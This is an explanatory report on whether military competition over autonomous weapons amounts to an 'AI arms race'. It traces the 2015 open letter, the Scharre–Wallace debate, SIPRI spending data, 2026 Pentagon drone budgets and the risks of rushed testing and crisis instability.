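# The "AI arms race" in the debate over autonomous weapons

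## What did the 2015 open letter mean by a "global AI arms race"?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Disarmament groups launched a campaign for a treaty against such weapons in 2013, and governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. On 28 July 2015, more than a thousand researchers and other supporters signed an open letter warning that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a "global AI arms race" would almost certainly follow. They meant that rival states would build AI-enabled weapons in response to one another. Whether this is happening remains in dispute, and the dispute is harder to follow because politicians and technology companies now use the same phrase for the competition to build the most capable AI.

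### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) counts an armed quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) as an autonomous weapon if it can search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make all the targeting decisions for them.

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had the idea for the letter, used chess to explain this kind of autonomy in a 2022 essay. A programmer writes a chess program and presses "start", and the program then chooses moves in positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise selects targets from what its camera records, information the operator did not have at launch. This definition does not require human-like intelligence or malice, so fairly crude machines can meet it. Russell leaves out antimissile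 systems, which fire without human intervention but at missiles instead of people.

### The campaign that came first

Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator. The campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of these weapons before any state fielded them. Several members had worked on the successful bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and the campaign wanted a similar ban.

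Most of the campaigners' reasons were legal and moral. They argued that a machine would lack the judgment to tell soldiers from civilians, and that nobody could say who was responsible when it killed the wrong person. They also warned that if some countries deployed the weapons, others might feel compelled to give up their own restraint, "leading to a destabilizing robotic arms race". In 2015 the AI researchers took this one argument from the campaigners and built their whole case on it.

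Russell has explained why. Human Rights Watch had recruited him in 2013, and he came to think that the emphasis on accidental civilian deaths was a strategic mistake. He believed that moral arguments alone would not sway the governments that mattered, especially when each distrusted the morals of all the others. He decided to appeal to national self-interest instead, by arguing that cheap weapons that could kill on a huge scale would leave even the strongest states less safe. Earlier in 2015 he had tried this argument on diplomats meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked it, but the Americans and the British did not, and Russell suspected that they wanted to keep their military superiority over any rival who might develop AI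 weapons. He next tried the argument in the open letter.

### The argument, step by step

The letter is four paragraphs long, and the steps of its central argument alternate between claims about technology and predictions about what states will do.

The signatories began by arguing that deploying autonomous weapons was feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. Informed estimates at the time varied widely. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates had put such weapons 20 to 30 years away, while Russell's robotics colleagues told him "18 months, tops". Russell himself reasoned that the parts already existed. Quadcopters could fly through narrow windows in formation, and the software in self-driving cars could track people and vehicles on video. A weapon was in some ways easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, while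 a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards. In 2017 a Russian ambassador still told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. By 2022 Russell could write that they existed and that forces were using them in some current conflicts. The signatories' forecast was much closer than the sceptics', although most military drones still needed human control in 2025.

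The letter then predicts that if any major military power pushes ahead, an arms race is "virtually inevitable". Its case that the danger is a race, rather than just a bad invention, depends entirely on this prediction, but the signatories offered no argument for it. Rival governments decide how to respond to a new weapon, and they might develop a countermeasure, seek a treaty or do very little.

The signatories argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need costly materials that are hard to get. They would therefore become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the Soviet assault rifle. The claim about materials is technical, and anyone can check it against a parts list. The signatories added that all significant military powers would be able to mass-produce the weapons, but whether those powers would choose to is another guess about governments. Russell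 later illustrated the scale with a scenario he called speculative, in which a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container could hold a million of them.

The signatories thought it "only a matter of time" before the weapons spread from armies to the black market, and from there to terrorists, dictators and warlords. The two kinds of claim are hard to separate here, because the spread depends on both how carefully states guard and sell their weapons and how easily others could copy them. Analysts still dispute how far such weapons would spread.

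The letter ends with a call for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control means that people keep real control over decisions to use force, though the standard has never been precisely agreed. The signatories did not define "offensive" either. The word makes their demand narrower than that of the campaigners, who wanted to prohibit all fully autonomous weapons. Both groups wanted an early ban. The campaigners had explained why in 2013, saying that changing course becomes difficult once states have invested money in a weapon and written new military doctrine around it.

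The signatories also made an argument to their own profession that would hold even if no arms race ever began. They said that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and that AI researchers should support a similar agreement on AI weapons, partly because such weapons could provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the field's benefits.

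In July 2015, the signatories wrote about whether to *start* an arms race, which implies that none had begun. Less than two years later, in an interview for *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), Toby Walsh, the Australian AI professor who led the work on the letter, described an arms race "happening amongst militaries around the world already, today". Either a race had begun in the meantime or people were reading the same evidence differently, and the letter gives no test for deciding which.

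### Who signed, and what their signatures were worth

Russell and Walsh announced the letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, helped to organise it and has kept the list of signatures. That list has grown a good deal, which is why published figures differ:

| Date | AI and robotics researchers | Others |
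|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | over 17,000 |
| Spring 2022 | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 |

*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) gives the earliest signature count. The next comes from *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015), which the campaign later updated, and the last from Russell. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter gives an undated total of 34,378 signatures.

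Newspapers focused on Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, but other signatories gave the letter more authority. They included at least 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with 21 of his staff. These people could speak with authority about what was feasible. But AI researchers have no special expertise in how rival governments behave, and the letter gave no reasons for that part of its argument.

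*The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*, published the following month in the American defence news site Defense One, made a fuller argument. The site's author archive attributes it to Heather Roff, a scholar who helped draft the letter and had addressed the same CCW meeting as Russell. Roff started from what she called the fear of relative gains, meaning that a state worries less about how strong it is than about whether a rival is catching up. Her main evidence was a statement by Robert Work, the US Deputy Defense Secretary, that losing technical superiority would undermine deterrence. Roff reasoned that the United States, to keep its lead, would build forces in which people and machines fight together. Its competitors would then want the same and look for ways to counter it, and each would push the technology further. She wrote that arms races of this kind make disputes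 between rivals more likely, and more likely to escalate.

Roff also explained how an expensive contest between great powers could produce the cheap weapons that the letter compared to Kalashnikovs. She argued that as the leading states move on to stronger AI, older and cruder systems become easier for everyone else to get, and that a basic computer for such a machine already cost about $30. Her argument is weakest on whether states were reacting to each other. Work's remarks show what the Pentagon wanted, but Roff simply asserted that competitors would follow, adding in brackets that they "already want it".

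In 2019, however, she rejected "arms race" as a description of global competition in AI. Introducing her article, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) summarised her view that the description was "fundamentally inaccurate" and potentially dangerous.

### The other "AI arms race"

People worried about very advanced AI have used the phrase differently, for a race to build such AI first, which need not involve weapons. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, calls building AI "the ultimate arms race" on the grounds that whoever builds the first advanced AI can take over the world. The competitors can be companies. An essay in TIME says they are driven by the worry that if a careful laboratory pauses, a more reckless one will get there first.

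The Future of Life Institute's 2017 principles for AI separated an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons from a race between companies, which they covered under "race avoidance". Few others have been so careful about the distinction. As early as 2018, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh) observed that people used the rhetoric of a race "sometimes in a military context, but also more broadly". *Mainframes*, a CSET study by researchers at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 news and policy articles from 2012 to 2019 and found that talk of AI as a competition, measured as a share of all AI articles, peaked in 2015. But the study counted corporate rivalry and the "battle for talent" together with weapons, so the peak is little evidence that the 2015 letter made the phrase "AI arms race" popular.

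The military and commercial contests are easy to confuse, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compares it to electricity or the combustion engine and concludes that the line between civilian and military uses will be blurry. The United States and China are also the main rivals in both contests. When Liu and Widder (2026) criticised the phrase this November in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, they wrote about chips, data centres and the Chinese language model DeepSeek. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes three dangers of a race to build superintelligent AI, the third being that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in an "AI arms race". The Pentagon means the military contest but measures itself against the commercial one. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo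 Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, quotes a January 2026 memorandum in which the department takes "the AI arms race" for granted and wants to be able to replace components "at commercial velocity".

Confusing the two leads to bad inferences about policy. A ban on autonomous weapons would not slow the contest over language models, and slowing that contest would not remove armed quadcopters, which need no frontier model. Walsh expected armies to field "stupid AI", and that was what worried him. In 2015 the phrase was used to argue for a ban. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), American policymakers now routinely invoke a race with China as a reason for light regulation at home, and Senator Ted Cruz, for one, has argued that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation".

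### Google drops its pledge

Google's policy on weapons mixed the two meanings. In 2018 thousands of its employees petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and dozens resigned (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). That June the company published its *AI Principles*, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to cause injury.

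Google removed that list from its website on 4 February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025), which cited screenshots of the earlier version. Asked about the change, Google pointed reporters to *Responsible AI*, a blog post published the same day. Fortune (2025) reported that it was written by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter. The post does not mention the abandoned pledge. Hassabis and Manyika gave as background "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that democracies should lead it. They also wrote that like-minded companies and governments should work together to build AI that "supports national security". In place of the list, Google would assess whether the benefits of each piece of work substantially outweighed its risks, in keeping with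 widely accepted principles of international law. Google (2026) still describes the revised principles as its guide.

Hassabis did not necessarily go back on his signature, because the 2018 pledge covered weapons in general, while the letter opposed only offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. A company could drop the pledge and still refuse to build the weapons the letter opposed. But the competition that Hassabis and Manyika cited as background for lifting a limit on weapons was the contest for leadership in AI as a whole. The 2015 signatories had also counted on the reluctance of AI researchers, writing that most "have no interest in building AI weapons". The Maven protest suggests they were right about many of their colleagues. That reluctance was enough to change Google's policy in 2018, but the company reversed the change seven years later.

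## Is military competition in AI really an arms race?

Military competition in AI was not an arms race in the strict sense at the end of 2025. An arms race in that sense is abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending or forces of rival states, driven by their rivalry, and American and Chinese spending has not grown that way. However, AI's tiny share of the defence budget, which people who deny that there is a race usually cite, is poor evidence about weapons as cheap as the ones the 2015 letter described. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for enough money to make the growth in American spending abnormally fast, if Congress agrees.

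### The case against the term

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He starts from Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more states to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry rather than domestic pressures. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10% and possibly as high as 20 or 25%. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but Scharre found that most look for unusually rapid growth in spending or forces.

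He accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but thought that AI did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had counted about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7% of a total above $700 billion. Companies were spending far more on AI, but mostly not on weapons, so including their money would make the word "arms" even less accurate.

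Scharre also objected that AI is not a weapon. He classed it as a general-purpose technology like the combustion engine, as Michael Horowitz had in a 2018 article that Scharre drew on. The largest military gains from such a technology may come indirectly, through economic growth. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7% in Russia, which industrialised late. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. States may well be racing to adopt AI across their economies, but most of that competition does not involve arms. Roff wrote in her 2019 article that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries".

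James Lewis, in an essay for the think tank CEPA, adds that it is hard to measure who is ahead in AI. In earlier arms races, anyone could count battleships or missiles. AI has many statistics and little agreement about which ones matter, so people can select figures to support almost any story.

These are good objections to calling the whole competition in AI an arms race, but they are weaker against the narrower claim about autonomous weapons. The combustion engine is also a general-purpose technology, yet states rearmed with tanks and aircraft in the 1930s. Armed quadcopters, like tanks, are weapons that governments can buy and count.

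### What a small budget share can show

Wallace's threshold applies to growth in a country's total military spending. The 0.7% figure is AI's share of that total in a single year, so it doesn't measure growth. AI spending could have been doubling every year or staying flat.

Wallace's test is nearly useless for small programmes, because a race in AI weapons would pass it only once the weapons had become expensive enough to noticeably raise the total military budget. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI research the following year, from $5 billion to $10 billion, the extra money would have raised a $700 billion budget by only 0.7%. To raise total growth by five percentage points, from Wallace's normal range to his threshold, AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in one year, to eight times its previous level.

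Many of these weapons are very cheap. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, describes a $1 billion American programme to supply combat units with about 340,000 small drones over two years. That is under $3,000 a drone, and the programme costs about 0.1% of one year's Pentagon budget. Two rivals could each respond to the other by buying hundreds of thousands of drones, with no visible effect on their total spending.

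Scharre himself gives the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War as a classic arms race, and it was a race in one class of weapon, the battleship. If that counts, a race in armed drones could too, and the growth in drones would be a better measure of it. The comparison is limited, because battleships were among the most expensive things a state could buy. Part of what made the classic races harmful was that they took more and more of each country's wealth, often for little or no advantage. A race in cheap drones might avoid that cost and still be dangerous for other reasons.

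Another reason to expect a small share is that armed forces now get much of their AI from companies that developed it at their own expense, so a defence budget leaves out much of the work behind an AI weapon. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the US Defense Department paid for 36% of the world's research and development in 1960 and now pays for about 3%.

### Total military spending

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates growth in military spending after inflation, as Wallace's test requires. The last column below shows average yearly growth over the nine years from 2016.

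| Country | Spending in 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Growth, 2016–25 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | 11% | 1.2% |
| China | $336 billion | 7.4% | 62% | 5.5% |
| Russia | $190 billion | 5.9% | 96% | 7.8% |
| Ukraine | $84 billion | 20% | 1,501% | 36% |

Neither the United States nor China meets the test. American spending has grown well below Wallace's normal rate. Chinese spending has grown slightly above it, and the rise in 2025, China's largest in a decade, was still under 10%. China spent 1.7% of its GDP on its forces in 2025, the same as its average since 2016, so its military budget has grown roughly in line with its economy. If China were in a spending spiral, that percentage should be rising.

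The fall in US military spending in 2025 makes the United States look more restrained than it was. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and most of the drop came from a lack of new aid for Ukraine. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, SIPRI's programme director, Nan Tian, called the decline "likely to be short-lived" because Congress had approved over $1 trillion for 2026.

States in an arms race are usually arming for a war that might happen. Spending is growing fastest in Russia and Ukraine, but much of that money pays for the war they are already fighting with each other.

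The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, 44% more than in 2026. If Congress granted all of it, the budget would grow several times faster than Wallace's threshold, even after inflation. But $350 billion of the request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. Without that money, the budget would grow by about 9% before inflation. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, describes the full request as a long shot.

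Even the full amount would not make an arms race by Wallace's definition unless China's spending also jumped for the same reason. Some of the American increase has other causes. Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that the package includes $47 billion to expand munitions production, and that the war with Iran had used up a lot of American munitions.

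### The drone request

Drone spending would grow much faster than the total. The 2027 request includes more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, three times the 2026 level, according to ExecutiveGov. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office the Pentagon set up in 2025, would rise by 24,070%, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. But the group was new and started with little money, so the tripling is a better guide to how fast American spending on this class of weapon would grow. Even that increase is far above any threshold Wallace used.

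In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems, or about 3.4% of the whole $1.45 trillion request. This money would come on top of regular appropriations. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the regular request at about $1,073 billion, so the $50 billion is equal to about 4.7% of that amount.

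Both figures are several times the 0.7% from 2020, but they measure something different. Bloomberg counted AI research, while Hegseth's money would also pay for hardware, and many drones still have a human pilot at the other end of a radio link. Oliverio breaks down a request of $53.6 billion for the Pentagon's Drone Dominance initiative, which may or may not be the same money:

| Purpose | Request |
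|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defences against unmanned systems | $14.4 billion |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Only about a twelfth of this is labelled as autonomy, although some systems under the other headings may also operate autonomously. The Congressional Research Service lists a separate request of $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". The 2020 share is therefore a poor guide to what the Pentagon wants now.

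The Pentagon has requested this money, but Congress has not approved it. All but $1 billion of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's request depends on reconciliation. The Congressional Research Service found that both armed services committees and the House appropriators had backed only the $1 billion. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted to restrict the group's funds until the Pentagon delivered reports that Congress had already demanded. Mesa reported that by 12 November the House had adopted a budget resolution with about $60 billion for all of defence, and that the Senate had not voted on one before the midterm elections.

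The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* instead moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into regular funding and names drones among its priorities, though the largest items are missiles. The committee dislikes reconciliation partly because, by its account, the Pentagon had committed only half the money from the previous package almost a year after Congress passed it.

### Who is responding to whom

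Even in the looser sense the 2015 signatories had in mind, a race requires both fast growth and rivals that respond to each other. The war in Ukraine is the clearest example of rivals doing this. An enemy can make a remotely piloted drone useless by jamming its radio link, but jamming doesn't stop a drone that can steer itself for the last part of its flight. Better jamming therefore makes onboard autonomy more valuable to both armies. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre told the Carnegie Council that he was seeing more innovation in jamming and in autonomy to respond to it. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute in 2026, says that both armies have reportedly used AI to guide swarms of drones over long distances and carry out strikes.

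It is hard to say how far this has gone. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, Scharre estimated that tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines, but said that most were remotely controlled and did not work together. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so a drone that homes in on a target its pilot has chosen does not count as one. The two armies are responding to each other by adding autonomy to their drones, but much of it falls short of the weapons the letter warned about.

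Other countries have a financial reason to copy them. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small boats packed with explosives and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. SIPRI says Russia is also buying large numbers of cheaper weapons and rapidly expanding its use of drones, partly to make up for the aircraft and armoured vehicles it has lost.

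The United States is now reorganising its forces around the same lesson. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A similar proposal already had support in Congress that June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, but it needs legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to choose a commander by 7 January and that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The start-up money is less certain because it depends on the same doubtful reconciliation bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous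 command* (Myers, 2026).

American officials explain these plans by pointing to Ukraine. Hegseth presented the command as an answer to "Ukraine's lesson". Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, defending the drone request to DefenseScoop (2026), cited Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones, cheaply and on a large scale. Learning from another country's war is different from responding to a rival's new weapon. But China is also part of the reason. According to Breaking Defense, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over an earlier programme, Replicator, that was buying cheap drones particularly for use in the Pacific. The Senate Appropriations Committee puts China first in its list of adversaries.

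There is much less evidence from China. According to the Kroc Institute essay, the Chinese military displayed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons at an exercise in 2025. SIPRI reports that China aims to modernise all its forces by 2035, but its examples of progress in 2025 are two prototype combat aircraft and a strategic bomber. Neither source gives a figure for Chinese autonomous weapons to compare with the American request. It is hard to tell from a display at an exercise how many of these machines China has bought, or whether it bought them in response to something the United States did.

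### A security dilemma and a contest of adoption

Scharre prefers to call the military competition in AI a security dilemma, a situation in which steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so that they respond. He took the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis and added Charles Glaser's point that making a rival less safe is not necessarily bad, because it may deter an attack. But the rival's response may leave both states with the same balance of power and less money, or with a worse kind of war. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither army gained a significant advantage. Scharre thinks AI could similarly leave everyone worse off, by speeding up war beyond human control or by tempting states to rush their testing.

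This description suits cheap drones better than Wallace's does, because it has no spending threshold. It is also close to what the 2015 signatories meant by an arms race, so Scharre's disagreement with them is partly about what the term means. But the description fits almost any military rivalry, and applying it to AI does not prove that the United States and China are responding to each other's AI weapons.

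By October 2025 Scharre was putting more emphasis on how well militaries use AI. He told Rodriguez that the competition was "clearly not an arms race" but "a contest of adoption". He accepted that the leading American laboratories might be six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones. But he put the US military at least five years behind those American laboratories in adopting AI, so in his view a one-year lead made no difference to it. He thought it unclear which country was better at finding good uses for the technology. He also repeated that AI accounted for about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, but that figure came from a Bloomberg count a couple of years old, and he cited it six months before the Pentagon published the details of its 2027 budget request.

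### The view that the race is real and must be won

Many American officials disagree with Scharre. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said of an AI arms race that "we're not yet in it". Two years later Will Roper, the Air Force's chief buyer, warned of a "digital arms race with China", as Scharre records. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to turn the armed forces into "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", according to the Kroc Institute essay.

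Their argument does not depend on Wallace's definition. Chinese companies have access to much the same commercial technology as American ones, and the US military fears that China may put it to use faster. Scharre's own history of industrialisation suggests that late adopters can lose a great deal. A rise in total spending is also a late warning. Major weapons can take many years to develop, so a government that waited for a rival's budget to grow by 10% might respond too late.

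This is a reasonable argument for preparing, but it is weaker evidence that a race is already under way, because officials would have the same reasons to warn of one even if none had begun. Lewis, in his CEPA essay, notes that people who declare an arms race are often pressing for more spending. The warnings can also affect what rivals do, which is why Scharre advises governments not to claim that there is an AI arms race. If Congress pays for the drones and China responds with a similar programme, the officials' prediction will have come true partly because they acted on it.

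## How could competition in autonomous weapons make war more dangerous?

Competition in autonomous weapons could make war more dangerous even if it never becomes an arms race in the strict sense. Rival armies, afraid of falling behind, might field unreliable weapons or automate so much of their fighting that people lose control of it. In a crisis, the weapons could give governments reasons to strike first. They could also spread to small states and armed groups. Armies have cut short testing of new weapons before, with fatal results, and armed groups already attack with drones. But no autonomous weapon is known to have started or widened a war, and the arguments that one could do so are based on comparisons with stock markets and Cold War false alarms.

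### An arms race in speed

Scharre thinks people and machines together would usually make better decisions than either alone, but machines react faster. In 2016 Robert Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines make faster decisions, "even if they're bad". An army that keeps people in charge might lose to one that does not, so it automates too, and its rival then has to become even faster. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed".

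Scharre took the idea from biology. In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described how animals evolve in response to each other, in "an unstable runaway escalation" of adaptations and counter-adaptations. As predators get faster, only the faster prey survive to breed, and the predators must then get faster again to catch them. Both end up faster, but neither is better off. This kind of race does not require military budgets to rise, so Scharre can call it an "arms race" even though he rejects that phrase for military spending. The comparison is imperfect because governments, unlike animals, can in principle agree to slow down.

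Some Chinese scholars have imagined a "battlefield singularity", the point at which fighting moves faster than people can make decisions. Political leaders might then struggle to limit a war or end it. Scharre thinks reaching that point might take several decades.

Interactions between automated programs have already produced unexpected results in civilian markets. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped to make share indices in New York fall sharply until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. They also describe how an out-of-print biology textbook reached a price of $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other, though neither program had to malfunction. An army could likewise test its own software thoroughly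 and miss the danger, because it cannot test that software against its rival's.

Nobody bought the textbook, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. A regulator can also stop all the traders in a market at once, but no one has that power over two armies at war. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that "there's no rough way to call timeout".

There is much less evidence from actual weapons. Since at least the 1980s, some air defences have had an automatic mode for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for people to respond, but crews have seldom used it in combat. In 2003 American Patriot air defences hit friendly forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Those accidents show that people can trust a fast machine too much, but they did not involve two rival systems triggering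 each other. In Ukraine, where armies are plainly competing in autonomy, they have so far pursued it mainly to overcome jamming, and speed has mattered less.

Commanders also have good reason to resist autonomous weapons, because they want control over their own forces. Scharre finds a strong belief among senior American officers that people should stay "in the loop", although official policy does not require it. But this restraint may depend on what rivals do. Altmann and Sauer quote Work as saying that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, then conceding that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force it to reconsider. Keeping a human supervisor may not solve the problem either. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) points out that the person who has to approve or veto each shot becomes a liability when the time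 to react is short enough.

### Rushed testing

An army that fears falling behind may also shorten its tests. If its rivals do the same, all of them could end up with weapons that fail in ways nobody has discovered. Scharre calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety.

His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. One of its hazards was the vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. The programme planned 103 tests of this hazard but ran only 33, because of what government investigators called "schedule pressures". In April 2000 the hazard caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Four crashes during development killed 30 in all, and the Pentagon carried on with the aircraft.

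The V-22 is good evidence that armed forces will skip safety tests when they are in a hurry, but weaker evidence that foreign rivals make them hurry, since the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre's closest examples of competition causing accidents come from business, where he suggests that companies rushing to beat each other may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. He infers that armies would rush AI weapons in the same way, which is reasonable because fear of a rival can shorten a schedule just as a budget deadline can.

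Skipping tests is more dangerous when a weapon uses AI. Paul Scharre explained in the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020) that many AI systems work very well in some settings and then fail badly when the setting changes slightly. Unlike a car company, which can test its software on the roads where customers will drive, an army cannot test a weapon in the next war, where an enemy will be trying to fool it. A 2019 study by the research organisation RAND found that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring that its AI was safe and worked properly.

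Scharre thinks talk of an arms race makes matters worse, because a government hurries in response to what it believes its rivals are doing. If American officials say that a race is on, their own programme managers have a reason to accept more risk, and so do Chinese managers who hear them. Both countries could rush their testing even if neither was close to fielding the weapon that the other feared. Scharre criticised Will Roper, the Air Force acquisition official who had warned of a "digital arms race", for writing that the only thing worse than fearing AI "is fearing not having it". Roper also wanted AI to be safe, but his main message was to move faster. Scharre had some sympathy for him, since an official trying to push new technology through a slow bureaucracy will not want to call it unreliable.

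Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, replies that "militaries want their systems to work". A weapon with serious safety flaws does not work well, and the difficulty of testing AI is one of the main obstacles to the American military adopting it. Scharre agrees that armies have strong reasons to want reliable weapons. But they also tolerate many accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. The people who built the V-22 surely wanted it to work too, but they did not know how dangerous it was, partly because they had not run the tests.

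Horowitz's own account of how people come to trust technology also weakens his reply. He argues that users tend to expect too much of a new technology at first, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and only later judge it accurately. He sees the greatest danger when enthusiasm is high enough for armies to field a system with unsolved safety problems. An army in that position wants its weapons to work and wrongly believes they do.

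### Pressure to strike first

Physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer argue that autonomous weapons would increase crisis instability, the pressure on rivals in a crisis to strike first or escalate quickly. During the Cold War, the superpowers put several warheads on each missile, which gave both sides more to fear from a first strike and more reason to launch before the enemy's warheads arrived. Altmann and Sauer think that swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate their own movements, could create similar pressure.

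If two rivals deployed swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other during a crisis, the software would have a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waited might not survive. The software could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or misread a sudden move by the other swarm, and fire. The other swarm would then respond to a real attack. Nobody could rehearse such an encounter, because it would depend on how the two sides' software interacted.

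People have prevented disasters like this before by doubting what their machines showed. American and Soviet early-warning systems gave false warnings of nuclear attack several times, once because someone had loaded a training tape. In 1983 a Soviet system falsely showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles. Radar operators told him they saw nothing, and he reported a malfunction. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and people would have even less time to stop a clash between two swarms.

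Altmann and Sauer also think that autonomous weapons would make deliberate attacks more tempting. An attacker would risk fewer of its own soldiers, the weapons could be cheap, and a swarm coming from many directions would be hard to stop. Altmann and Sauer accept that none of these advantages is radically new, but they think that together they favor whoever attacks first. Swarms might even damage a nuclear force's antennas or launchers. An attacker might doubt that such a strike would work, but the possibility alone would make nuclear rivals more nervous.

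These arguments concern weapons that Altmann and Sauer described in 2017 as "not yet operational". They also said that the same dangers would not arise against an enemy without such weapons. Scharre is more cautious about how far an accident would escalate. He told the Future of Life Institute that a malfunctioning weapon would "probably not" cause an entire war, but could make a crisis much harder to calm. A government whose weapon had killed someone by mistake would have to persuade its enemy that the killing was accidental while the enemy was under pressure to retaliate.

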